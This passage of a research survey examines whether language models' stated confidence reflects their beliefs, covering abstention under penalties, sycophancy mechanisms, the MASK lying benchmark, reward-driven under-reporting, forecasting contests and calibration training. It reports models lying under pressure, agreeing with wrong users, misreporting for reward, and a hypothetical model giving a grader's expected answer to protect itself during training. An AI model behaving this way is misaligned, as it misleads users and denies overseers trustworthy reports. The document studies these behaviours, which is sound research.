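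Pushing toward low confidence made the model withdraw more answers. Pushing toward high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model already rarely withdrew answers. Pushing along the direction specific to token probabilities also changed its decisions. The ratings and the decisions therefore seem to share an internal cause that token probabilities do not fully capture. The written rating did not cause the decisions, because the model did not see it when deciding.

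This is one test on 200 questions in one model. Its result fits another of Kumaran's findings. A probe of Gemma 4's activations just after the answer predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of only about 0.66. The confidence signal stored there may be mostly about whether to keep the answer.

### When the price of a mistake changes

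If a stated 80% works as a probability, the model should decide differently at different stakes. A model that is 80% sure should answer when the penalty for a mistake equals the reward for a right answer, and decline when the penalty is ten times the reward.

GPT-4o adjusted to such changes, but not accurately. In *Causal Evidence*, the prompt told it to answer only if its confidence was above a threshold, which the researchers varied from 0% to 100%. They measured confidence by the calibrated token probability of its answer to the same question when it could not abstain. The threshold at which the model was equally likely to answer or abstain was roughly

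1.80 × confidence − 97.6.

At 80% confidence this gives a threshold of about 46%, whereas a model following the instruction would be undecided at 80%. At 60% confidence it gives about 10%. GPT-4o was much more cautious than the instruction required, especially when it was less sure. The same prompt had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers wrote 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain most at a threshold of 100%, so Gemma's results depend on the wording they chose.

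Other models hardly responded to the stakes. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models that they would earn 1 point for a right answer, lose *L* points for a wrong one and score zero for declining. Answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above *L*/(1 + *L*), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 point, 91% for 10 and 99% for 100. The models, which included GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, answered almost every question whatever the penalty. Telling them to use their confidence to decide made almost no difference.

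On a set of very hard expert questions, GPT-5-mini's stated confidence averaged 67% when the penalty was 10 points or more, so it should have declined most of them. Its decisions agreed with its stated confidence only 26% of the time. When Wang and colleagues used the formula to decide from its stated confidence which questions to answer, its average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. Its stated confidence therefore contained useful information that the model had not acted on, although declining every question would have scored higher still.

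Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, investigated why models fail at this. He tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters under a scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed in a later version of their work on hallucination. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns nothing, and abstaining earns *t* points, so a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above *t*.

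Telling the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%. But with this instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by only 0.8 percentage points. The 91% rate was therefore mostly a response to the wording of the instruction rather than a sign that the models were applying the threshold.

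The flat rate could be rational if the models believed that nearly all their answers had less than a 50% chance of being right. But without the extra line, abstention fell by 5.5 points when the threshold rose, which would be irrational if their beliefs stayed the same. On up to 40% of questions, one model declined to answer at one threshold and then answered at a higher one.

Moon tested whether the models merely lacked a good estimate of their own accuracy by giving them one. He showed each model its own earlier answer, told it the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models scored 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, but when they were not given a probability, they also abstained at nearly the same rate whatever the threshold.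 Some of the smaller models' choices depended about as much on their own assessment of the answer as on the supplied probability, so for them the test does not fully isolate the failure to apply a threshold.

More capable models seem to do better. Moon notes that the four frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' study abstained more as the threshold rose, though at 75% and 90% they would have scored higher by always abstaining. GPT-5.6 Terra came close to the instructed thresholds in Smolin and Wilder's tasks, which also let the models reason before deciding. So the poor results from small models and models of early 2026 may not apply to the best current ones.

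### Ranking answers and weighing costs

These results are compatible with Kumaran's. He compared different answers under the same instructions and found that models were more likely to stand by answers they had rated highly. Wang and colleagues and Moon changed the penalty for a mistake and found that this hardly affected which answers models gave. A model can rank its answers by confidence and act on that ranking without treating its confidence as a number to weigh against a penalty.

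This limits what researchers can infer about a model's beliefs from its choices. If GPT-5-mini states 67% confidence and still answers when a mistake loses 100 points, an economist who assumed the choice reflected its belief would infer a probability above 99% and conclude that the model had understated its confidence by at least 32 percentage points. With a penalty of 1 point, the economist would find no gap between the same choice and the stated 67%. Researchers can measure a model's belief from its choices only if they have checked that those choices change with the odds.

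## Do a model's reports shift with its audience and incentives?

A model's reports sometimes shift with its audience and incentives, but a report that shifts is not always shaded, meaning moved away from what the model believes. Researchers can test for shading by keeping the evidence the same, changing who will see the report or how it will be rewarded, and measuring both the report and the belief. Suppose a model reads five news articles and gives an event a 70% chance. A researcher repeats the request with the same articles but adds that a newspaper will publish only the boldest correct forecast. If the model now reports 85%, and a good estimate of its belief is still 70%, it has shaded its report upward.

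| Report | Estimate of belief | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Stays the same | Shading |
| Changes | Changes too | The model's belief changed |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | No response to this incentive, though a trained-in bias or readout failure is still possible |

Economists could only compare private forecasters with Federal Reserve economists, who differ in more than their incentives. A researcher can instead use instructions to put the same model under each set of incentives. Keeping the evidence the same is difficult, because describing the audience often also gives the model information about the question.

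### Agreeing with users

Much of the research on audiences concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. A model might answer a question correctly on its own, but give a wrong answer after the user writes "I believe the answer is B". It may be saying what the user wants to hear, like the worker in Prendergast's economic model who is paid for agreeing with the boss. Or it may be giving too much weight to the user's opinion as evidence.

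*BASIL* (2025) separates these explanations by comparing the effect of a user's belief with that of the same belief held by someone else. Suppose a model gives a claim a 40% chance, but gives it 50% when told that a stranger believes it and 65% when told that the user does. The stranger's belief raises the log-odds by 0.41, which could be a response to evidence. The further increase of 0.62 is specific to the user.

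*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) presents evidence that mostly favours overweighting. The researchers tested four recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, on multiple-choice questions they had answered correctly. They added a sentence to each question supporting a plausible wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer far more often when the sentence cited a professor, a textbook or several independent sources than when it gave the user's own opinion. When a user and a more trustworthy source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly followed the source. But a user's opinion had more influence than a friend's.

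The same researchers also told the models either that the user would see the answer and could reply, or that only a private grader would see it. The user's wrong suggestion had about the same effect in both cases. The models could say who would see the answer, and they used this information in a points game where it mattered, so they had not simply ignored the instructions.

This experiment comes close to testing for shading, and it found little. However, the prompts always said that only factual correctness would affect the score, so the experiment changed the audience without offering a reward for pleasing it. Training that rewarded agreement could also have instilled a habit of agreeing, which would be equally strong in both conditions. The result is therefore evidence against models working out what a particular reader wants to hear, but not against a trained habit of agreeing.

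A model that rarely agrees with users may simply resist suggestions, including correct ones. In another of Shapira and colleagues' tests, where half of the suggestions were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When the suggestion came from a credible source, the rates were 27% and 98%. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) criticises the usual measure, the share of answers that change after a user objects, because it counts correcting a mistake the same as giving in. Under pressure, one model reworked the arithmetic and corrected itself, while another changed its answer without recalculating.

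### Did the belief change, or only the answer?

If a model retrieved the right answer and then replaced it to please the user, the right answer should appear somewhere in its activations. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this. The seven small models it studied agreed with users' wrong opinions 63.7% of the time on average. For two of them, the paper converted the activations at each layer into scores for the possible answers, as if that layer were the last. In Llama-3.1-8B, the right answer took the lead in the later layers when the prompt contained no opinion, but never gained a strong lead when it contained one.

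This method detects only answers that are already in the form the output layer uses. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, therefore copied activations between prompts with and without an opinion. In Llama-3.1-8B, the opinion began to affect the last token of the prompt around layer 12, but the model did not retrieve an answer until layer 17. Disabling a small set of attention heads that carried the opinion removed most of the agreement but barely affected accuracy on ordinary questions. So the opinion seems to change which answer the model retrieves, which is closer to changing its belief than to concealing it.

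Chen and colleagues found that when the user only asked "Are you sure?", a different set of heads suppressed the model's original answer and promoted another.

Shapira and colleagues found further evidence that models treat a user's opinion much like other information. In each of two small models with billions of weights, they identified 1,000 weights that supported agreement with users and set them to zero. The models then agreed with users less, but also became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. When they selected weights again using only examples with reliable sources, about a third were the same as in the first selection.

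A model's activations differ when it gives in to a user. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on ordinary true and false statements and tested them on answers that Llama-3.3-70B had changed to match the user's. These probes did little better than chance (AUROC about 0.55), but a probe trained on many kinds of falsehood, including these answers, detected them well. Ying and colleagues conclude that the model represents its own sycophancy. The probe may instead have learned to detect a conflict between the user's answer and the one the model would otherwise have given. That would not show that the model considered its new answer false.

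Two more studies found internal signs of sycophancy. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) found that models encode agreement with a mistaken user separately from agreement with a user who is right. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) found that probes on a small reasoning model could detect a shift toward the user's answer that was not visible in the model's written reasoning.

Whether a model seems to have changed its belief can depend on which measure a researcher uses. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tracked four measures of confidence through the same conversations. In Qwen2.5-7B, stated confidence fell as the user kept talking, even when accuracy stayed the same, while the likelihood of the answer's tokens often rose. A probe trained to detect correct first answers gave higher readings after the model switched to a right answer, but also after it repeated a wrong one. The probe result held up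 on new questions for Qwen2.5-7B and had some support from Llama-3-8B, but not from four other models.

Another way to check whether a model sincerely believes a statement is to ask it to prove both the statement and its negation. *BrokenMath* (2025) tests whether models will try to prove false mathematical statements. It also asked Qwen3-4B to prove the negations of those statements, and the model tried to do so 97.7% of the time. Its attempts therefore depended more on the request than on any settled belief. But attempting a proof on request is a weaker commitment than telling someone that the statement is true.

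### What models say under pressure

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares what models say when a falsehood would be useful with what they say when asked neutrally. Each of its 1,500 examples is about a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the fact, for instance while writing a press statement. In separate conversations, neutral prompts ask about the same fact three times.

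If the model's neutral answers are consistent, Ren and colleagues treat them as its belief. Another model identifies which version of the fact each response supports. A response under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts the belief, even if the belief is mistaken, but an evasive response does not. The researchers left out prompts that offered new evidence, because these could change the model's belief as well as its statement.

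In tests of 30 models in early 2025, the lying rate was 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 45% for GPT-4o and 63% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Models also acknowledged in self-reports that they had lied. The tested models are now old, so these rates should not be applied to current ones.

The MASK results do not show how often the models lied in ordinary use. Scale Labs, which publishes a MASK leaderboard, says people wrote the prompts adversarially against a set of models including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In most categories, 15% to 25% of the prompts asked for the false statement directly, and in the disinformation category about half did. A model that complies with such a request may be following instructions, as a copywriter would, without calculating what it gains from the lie.

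MASK is good evidence that a model's statements can change under pressure while its answer to a neutral question stays the same. But it does not measure what the model believes during the pressured conversation, and it mostly tests plain facts, so it cannot show whether a model would raise a forecast from 70% to 80% to please someone.

### Incentives spelled out and incentives inferred

Models can follow an incentive to misreport when a prompt makes it explicit. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), five Qwen and DeepSeek models had to rate, from 0 to 1, how much each part of a question influenced their answer. Researchers can check a rating by altering that part several times and counting how often the answer changes. They have the resources to check only some of the parts, and they score the ratings for those parts with a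 version of the Brier score.

Suppose that altering one part changes the answer half the time, and that an auditor tries three alterations. An honest report of 0.5 has an expected penalty of 0.5 × 0.5 / 3, or about 0.08, because three trials give a noisy estimate. If the auditor checks only the parts that the model reports as important, the model can avoid this penalty by reporting zero. Honesty then no longer gives the lowest expected penalty, even though the score is proper. If the auditor chooses parts without looking at the report, reporting zero has an expected penalty of 0.33 when that part is checked, so honesty is better.

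The models chose from a list of possible reports, including a truthful one and one that listed every part as zero. When the prompt showed each option's expected reward, they almost always chose what earned the higher reward, whether that meant under-reporting or telling the truth. When the prompt only described the auditor's rule, they adapted to it much less.

The prompts told the models to maximise their reward, and the explicit version told them to pick the option with the highest figure. A false report therefore also followed instructions, so the experiment does not show that a model would misreport on its own initiative. The models responded less strongly to a described rule, which fits the earlier finding that many models hardly change their decisions when the penalty for a mistake changes. But when the researchers ran 20 rounds and showed the two strongest models their running score,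 those models began under-reporting early and continued to do so. More capable models may need less help to notice such an incentive.

### An expected answer during training

In training, a model's answers affect how it will behave later, which could give it another reason to misreport. Suppose a model believes one answer is right but can tell that the grader expects another. It might give the expected answer because it reasons that losing reward for an honest one would train it to be less honest.

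If developers found such reasoning in a training record, and it was accurate, the model's report would differ from its belief. But a single episode would show only that a model can reason this way, not how often it does or whether the reasoning caused the answer. The model might have given the expected answer because training rewards expected answers. To find the cause, researchers would need to repeat the problem many times while varying what the model knew about the training.

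### Contests between forecasting models

Forecasting benchmarks can create the same incentive to misreport as human contests. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) gives an example in which one event affects many questions. Suppose a model is asked in September 2024 about US policy in 2025, and it gives each party an even chance of winning the presidential election. An honest forecast would average over both results. A model that instead answers every question as if one party were certain to win will score very well if that party wins and badly if it loses.

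Their worked example uses a series of coin flips. A hidden event, with even odds, decides whether every coin has a two-thirds chance of heads or a one-third chance. Before seeing any flips, an honest forecaster should give each one a 50% chance of heads. The table shows the expected logarithmic loss per flip, where lower is better:

| Forecast for every flip | If the coins favour heads | If the coins favour tails | Average |
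|---|---|---|---|
| 67% heads | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 33% heads | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| 50% heads | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The honest forecaster has the best average score, but one of the other two will almost certainly win if there are enough flips. The logarithmic score is proper, so the problem comes from rewarding only first place. Adding questions does not help if they all depend on the same event. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, so that a lucky guess about one election cannot decide the ranking.

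People do exploit this incentive. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who described choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning. The winner scored each answer by dividing its probability of being right by the number of competitors with similar predictions, which is essentially the formula in Ottaviani and Sørensen's contest model.

It was unclear in 2025 whether language models do the same. A model would need to answer related questions consistently to bet on one election result throughout a benchmark, and Paleka and colleagues noted that the models were not very consistent. No study appears to have shown a model deliberately betting this way.

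A benchmark could still favour overconfident models even if their reports match their beliefs exactly. If developers test many models and keep the one with the highest score, they may select one that happened to lean toward the actual election result.

### Reputation

There also appear to be no direct tests of whether models adjust their forecasts to protect a reputation. The closest experiment, in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026), concerns votes. The prompt told each of six models that it was at a meeting of 20 people choosing whether to display a banana or an apple. It assigned the model a private preference for one fruit and said that several colleagues preferred the other. The model then voted.

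Four of the six models followed their colleagues more often when the ballot showed their names than when it was anonymous. Five of the six conformed more when they were also told that the vote would affect a later evaluation. GPT-5.1 hardly responded to the named ballot but conformed much more once told about the evaluation.

The colleagues' opinions were the same in each comparison, so the change in votes is unlikely to come from new evidence about the fruit. It fits the prediction of reputation models that reports move toward the public view when others will judge them. But there was no right answer, and the model's only preference was the one the prompt assigned. Voting for the banana might also be a reasonable way to get along with colleagues without saying anything false.

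A direct test would give a model the same articles and the same published forecast from other people each time, ask it for a probability, and vary only what it stood to gain. In one version, a client would judge how well informed the model seemed. In another, only the most accurate of many forecasters would win a prize. The economic models often predict that the report will move toward the published forecast in the first version and away from it in the second. Researchers would also need to estimate the model's belief in each version, to check that only the report had changed.

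## Can scoring rules and training make reports match beliefs?

Developers can make a model's stated probabilities much more accurate by scoring them against actual outcomes during training, but this does not necessarily make the probabilities match the model's beliefs. A proper scoring rule favours honesty when forecasters choose the report they expect to score best, given their beliefs. Training instead reinforces reports that scored well against actual outcomes. If a model is 90% confident in its answers but only 70% of them are right, a Brier reward pushes its reported confidence toward 70%, whether or not its belief changes.

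### Paying for right answers and accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to reason about a question, answer it, and state the probability *q* that the answer is right. The reward is a point for correctness minus a Brier penalty:

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²,

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward simplifies to

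*p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The expected reward is highest when the probability the model states, *q*, equals the true probability that its answer is right, *p*. The expected reward is then *p*², so the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 on average if the model states 70%, while one with a 40% chance earns 0.16 if it states 40%.

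Without the point for correctness, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier penalty alone, its accuracy fell to zero and its calibration became perfect.

The logarithmic score can cause the same problem even with a point for correctness, because its penalties are larger. An answer with a 50% chance of being right scores 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores zero. The deliberately wrong answer scores better whenever the best available answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues tested this with a guessing game in which the prompt allowed the model to give an invalid answer if it was very unsure. The model trained with the logarithmic score gave an invalid answer almost every time, while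 the one trained with the Brier score kept guessing and was right 34% of the time. The logarithmic score did not cause this problem on ordinary factual questions.

For the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six other sets of questions:

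| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | Other tasks: accuracy | Other tasks: ECE | Other tasks: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The Brier penalty reduced accuracy only slightly and made the model almost perfectly calibrated on HotpotQA. AUROC also changed, so the penalty did more than uniformly lower the model's confidence. On the other tasks, calibration error was less than half that under the correctness reward, but still large. When the model gave several incompatible answers to the same unfamiliar question, its confidence in them often added up to more than 100%. The method also worked less well on Qwen3-8B, where ECE on HotpotQA was 0.23, compared with 0.36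 after training on correctness only.

Adding a Brier penalty to the reward improved calibration more than asking the model to analyse its uncertainty. Asking for this analysis reduced the correctness-trained model's expected calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the model trained with the Brier penalty had an error of 0.09 even without writing an analysis. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward by also using the confidence a model states during its reasoning.

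### Training answers and confidence separately

The combined reward can reduce accuracy more on harder problems. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* reports that Qwen3-8B solved 40.0% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition after training on correctness alone, but 32.8% when the training also included the Brier penalty.

The paper attributes this to a conflict between accuracy and calibration. Rewarding correct answers tends to make a model more confident, but an overconfident model must become less confident to be better calibrated. If one reward covers the whole response, training for both goals pushes the same parameters in opposite directions.

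The proposed solution is to have the model write its confidence after its answer and to train the two parts separately. The reward for correctness affects only the reasoning and answer tokens, and a second reward affects only the confidence tokens. The second reward compares the stated confidence with a target that combines whether this answer was right with the share of the model's eight attempts at the question that were right.

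Across five mathematics tests, the model trained this way averaged 60.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.128. The model trained with the combined reward averaged 56.5% and 0.139, so separating the two parts mainly improved accuracy.

The confidence reward is not a proper score, because it is based on absolute error. Suppose a model gets six of eight attempts right but cannot tell which ones, and the two parts of the target have equal weight. The target is 0.875 for a right answer and 0.375 for a wrong one. Since most answers are right, the model does best to state 87.5% every time, although its chance of being right is 75%. The paper's proof that separate training produces accurate probabilities assumes a strictly proper score, so it does not apply to the reward used in the experiments and does not explain the good calibration they found.

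### Five proper scores, five different forecasters

Training with different proper scores can produce different forecasters. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained five copies of GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a ceasefire by a given date. The copies differed only in their reward, which was the logarithmic score, the Brier score, the spherical score, or one of two scores from the beta family. Beta scores let the designer choose where on the probability scale errors are penalized most. Beta(2,8) gives more weight to errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) to errors near 50%.

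These are the results on 965 new questions:

| Reward | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

Every reward improved the forecasts, but Beta(8,8) improved calibration only a little. Turtel and colleagues attribute the differences to how training uses the scores. Training compares eight forecasts for each question and reinforces the better ones by an amount that depends on the rule. If the event happens, raising a forecast from 5% to 10% improves the logarithmic score about seven times as much as raising it from 50% to 55%. With the Brier score, it is only about twice as much. The same report is best under every rule, but a model trained for a limited time (200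 steps here) may not reach it, and its forecasts change differently during training under each rule.

Some of the differences were due to chance. When the researchers repeated the training three times with each score, the logarithmic and Brier scores produced the same average AUROC. The models trained on the logarithmic score even had a slightly better average Brier score than those trained on the Brier score.

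Brier and logarithmic training differed more consistently in the kinds of error they produced. The researchers used a statistical model to divide forecast errors into bias (forecasts that are too high or too low overall), lack of information about the outcome, and noise (random variation). Brier training produced more informative forecasts, while logarithmic training produced forecasts with less bias and noise.

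The five copies began as the same model and read the same news summaries. Either the different rewards gave them different beliefs, or at least some of the copies did not report their beliefs after training, even though every reward was proper.

### How the training algorithm can distort a proper score

GRPO, a training method that compares responses in a group, can favour the wrong report even when the scoring rule is proper. Subtracting the group's average score is harmless, but the standard version also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed in *ALPHABET* that this division can change which probability training favours.

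Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the model's forecasts vary slightly around 70%. Their Brier scores will vary about 2.3 times as much if the event does not happen as if it does, so dividing by the standard deviation reduces the relative weight of the cases where it does not happen. The weights on the two outcomes, originally 0.7 and 0.3, become proportional to 0.7/0.3 and 0.3/0.7, and training pulls the forecasts toward 84%. As the forecasts rise, this target rises too.

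With more than two possible outcomes, the distortion can also make forecasts too cautious, but in the experiments by Ye and colleagues it made them too extreme. Dividing by the standard deviation worsened both the Brier and logarithmic scores but hardly changed how often the outcome the model rated most likely was correct, so checking only accuracy would have missed the problem. Damani and colleagues and Turtel and colleagues had both left out the division.

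### Better evidence or better use of it?

A model that searches for its own evidence can forecast badly because it finds the wrong articles or because it draws the wrong probability from the articles it finds. Ye and colleagues call the first problem the information gap and the second the reporting gap, and show that the two add up to the total shortfall in a proper score.

For example, suppose the articles a model finds support a 70% chance, but all the available evidence would support 80% in half of such cases and 60% in the other half. Under the Brier score, the missing information adds an average of 0.1², or 0.01, to the model's penalty. Reporting 90% instead of 70% adds another 0.2², or 0.04.

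Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air to search dated news articles and forecast the outcomes of 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket. The model forecast most events on several dates before the outcome was known and received a Brier reward for each forecast. On 230 later events, the trained model chose the right outcome 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6% before training, and its Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626. These Brier scores are higher than those above partly because they add up the squared errors for every possible outcome.

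To find the source of the improvement, the researchers saved the articles that the model found before and after training. They then gave both sets to the original and trained models, which had to forecast without searching. These are the Brier scores:

| Forecaster | No articles | Articles found before training | Articles found after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
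| Trained model | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |

The articles found after training were more useful to both models, and to GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But about four fifths of the total improvement, from 0.702 to 0.628, came from forecasting better with the same articles. More than half of that advantage remained when the models had no articles, so much of what the model learned was probably how to assign probabilities better in general.

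The reporting gap is the difference between the model's report and the best forecast anyone could make from the articles, which may not be what the model believes. A model that reasons badly but sincerely reports its conclusion still has a reporting gap. So the experiment shows that training improved how the model turned evidence into probabilities, but not that its reports came closer to its beliefs.

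### When some outcomes count more than others

A proper score stops being proper if its weight depends on what happens. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 60% chance, but the Brier penalty counts only half if the event happens. The expected penalty for reporting *p* is

0.5 × 0.6(1 − *p*)² + 0.4*p*²,

which is lowest when *p* is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. The forecaster should therefore report 43%. If the penalty counted double when the event happened, the best report would be 75%.

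In *Time preference effects in forecasting*, Hoga and Lehmann (2026) show that delayed rewards can unintentionally give some outcomes more weight than others. Suppose a forecaster predicts whether a volcano will erupt in the next 20 years, and is scored when it erupts or, if it doesn't, after 20 years. A forecaster who prefers earlier rewards will give more weight to an eruption, and does best by reporting a probability higher than the one they believe.

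Hoga and Lehmann used predictions from Metaculus, a forecasting website that awards reputation points using the logarithmic score, to compare events with a fixed date, such as elections, with events that could happen at any time before a deadline. Among 202 active forecasters, after adjusting for topic, the average forecast was about 70% for fixed-date events that happened 70% of the time, but 79% for equally common events that could happen early.

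Forecasters might also sincerely overestimate how soon things will change. Hoga and Lehmann think this is unlikely because the forecasts were too low on a small set of questions that asked whether something would not happen. But anyone who sincerely overestimates the chance of a change will also underestimate the chance of no change, so the finding rules out a general preference for high numbers but not a mistaken belief.

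Hoga and Lehmann's preferred remedy is to ask what will have happened by a fixed date and to give no rewards until then. This removes the distortion, but forecasters must wait a long time for rewards on long-range forecasts and may lose interest.

Training questions can create a similar problem for a language model, even though it does not wait years for its reward. Suppose developers in 2026 collect questions about whether events will happen by 2030 and keep only those with known answers. The set will include events that have already happened but miss most of those that never happen. Hoga and Lehmann left such questions out of their analysis for this reason. A model trained on this set with a proper score would learn to state probabilities that are too high, and might come to believe them.

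### Teaching a small model how often it is right

Developers can also train a model on examples of suitable confidence instead of using rewards. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried this with Gemma 3 4B, with success criteria published in advance. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the number of right answers determined a confidence target, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. Cacioli then trained the model to give its most common answer followed by the target. Cacioli calls this measure self-consistency, but counting right answers requires an answer key, so the targets also contained information about which answers were correct.

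The planned experiment failed. To avoid teaching the model wrong answers, Cacioli had kept only the 1,107 questions on which the model's most common answer was right. Nearly all of these had high confidence targets, so the model could learn to output "95%" regardless of the question. The AUROC of its stated confidence on new questions fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. Under the published plan, Cacioli had to stop after this result.

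Cacioli then made an unplanned attempt with all 2,000 questions, and this time AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence targets scored 0.501, so the improvement came from the targets, not from practice at writing percentages. On a multiple-choice test of other subjects, AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616.

The second model learned to sort its answers into two groups, but not to report accurate probabilities. It reported 5% or 95% almost every time, probably because the model had got either none or all of its attempts right on 85% of the training questions. Its answers were right 22% of the time when it reported 5%, and 77% when it reported 95%. Accuracy on new trivia questions fell again, to 49.7%. This was an unplanned test of one small model, so it needs repeating.

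A probe could provide more finely graded training targets. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found that a probe trained on trivia questions was better calibrated than two models' stated confidence, and that this held on other factual questions. The paper proposes training a model's stated confidence with information from its hidden states. This would link the model's reports to its activations, although the probe's estimate might not be the model's belief.

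### Did training change the report or the belief?

Better calibration does not prove that a model has become more sincere. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in its answers before training and 70% afterwards, and is right 70% of the time throughout. If it believed 70% all along, training has made its reports match its beliefs. If its belief fell from 90% to 70%, it was sincere both times. If it still believes 90%, training has made its reports better calibrated but less sincere. Its answers and stated probabilities would be the same in all three cases.

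Researchers could distinguish these cases by estimating the model's belief before and after training, but most of these studies did not. Turtel et al. and Ye et al. evaluated their models by the forecasts the models gave. Cacioli's probes separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of up to 0.837 before training, but Cacioli did not repeat the measurement afterwards.

Damani and colleagues trained a probe only on the model rewarded for correctness. The probe's AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.55, well below the 0.69 for the stated confidence of the model trained with the Brier penalty. Calibration training may therefore have improved the model's estimate as well as its reporting of that estimate. But the probe was simple and read only the final layer. A separate language model trained to judge the same answers reached 0.66, so the probe probably missed some of the available information.

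*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) examines the activations of a model trained for calibration, at the token where the model states its confidence. The paper concludes that the pre-trained model already had a useful signal, and that training improved the late step that turns this signal into words. If so, training changed the report more than the belief. But activations this close to the written number may mostly reflect the report, and they cannot show whether an earlier estimate also changed.

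The best before-and-after evidence comes from a different kind of training, reinforcement learning with a checkable reward. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) fitted a probe before this training and applied it unchanged afterwards. The probe could still read the models' internal state even when they had started giving the same verdict every time. Training had changed those models' reports but left much of the underlying information in place.

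A before-and-after study of calibration training would need both an unchanged probe and a refitted one. A probe refitted after training could learn a new pattern and hide the loss of the old one. *Honesty Is a Race* cites a finding by Nabi that GRPO can rotate the direction a probe reads while a refitted probe stays just as accurate, so an unchanged probe might give different readings even if the model had kept the same information.
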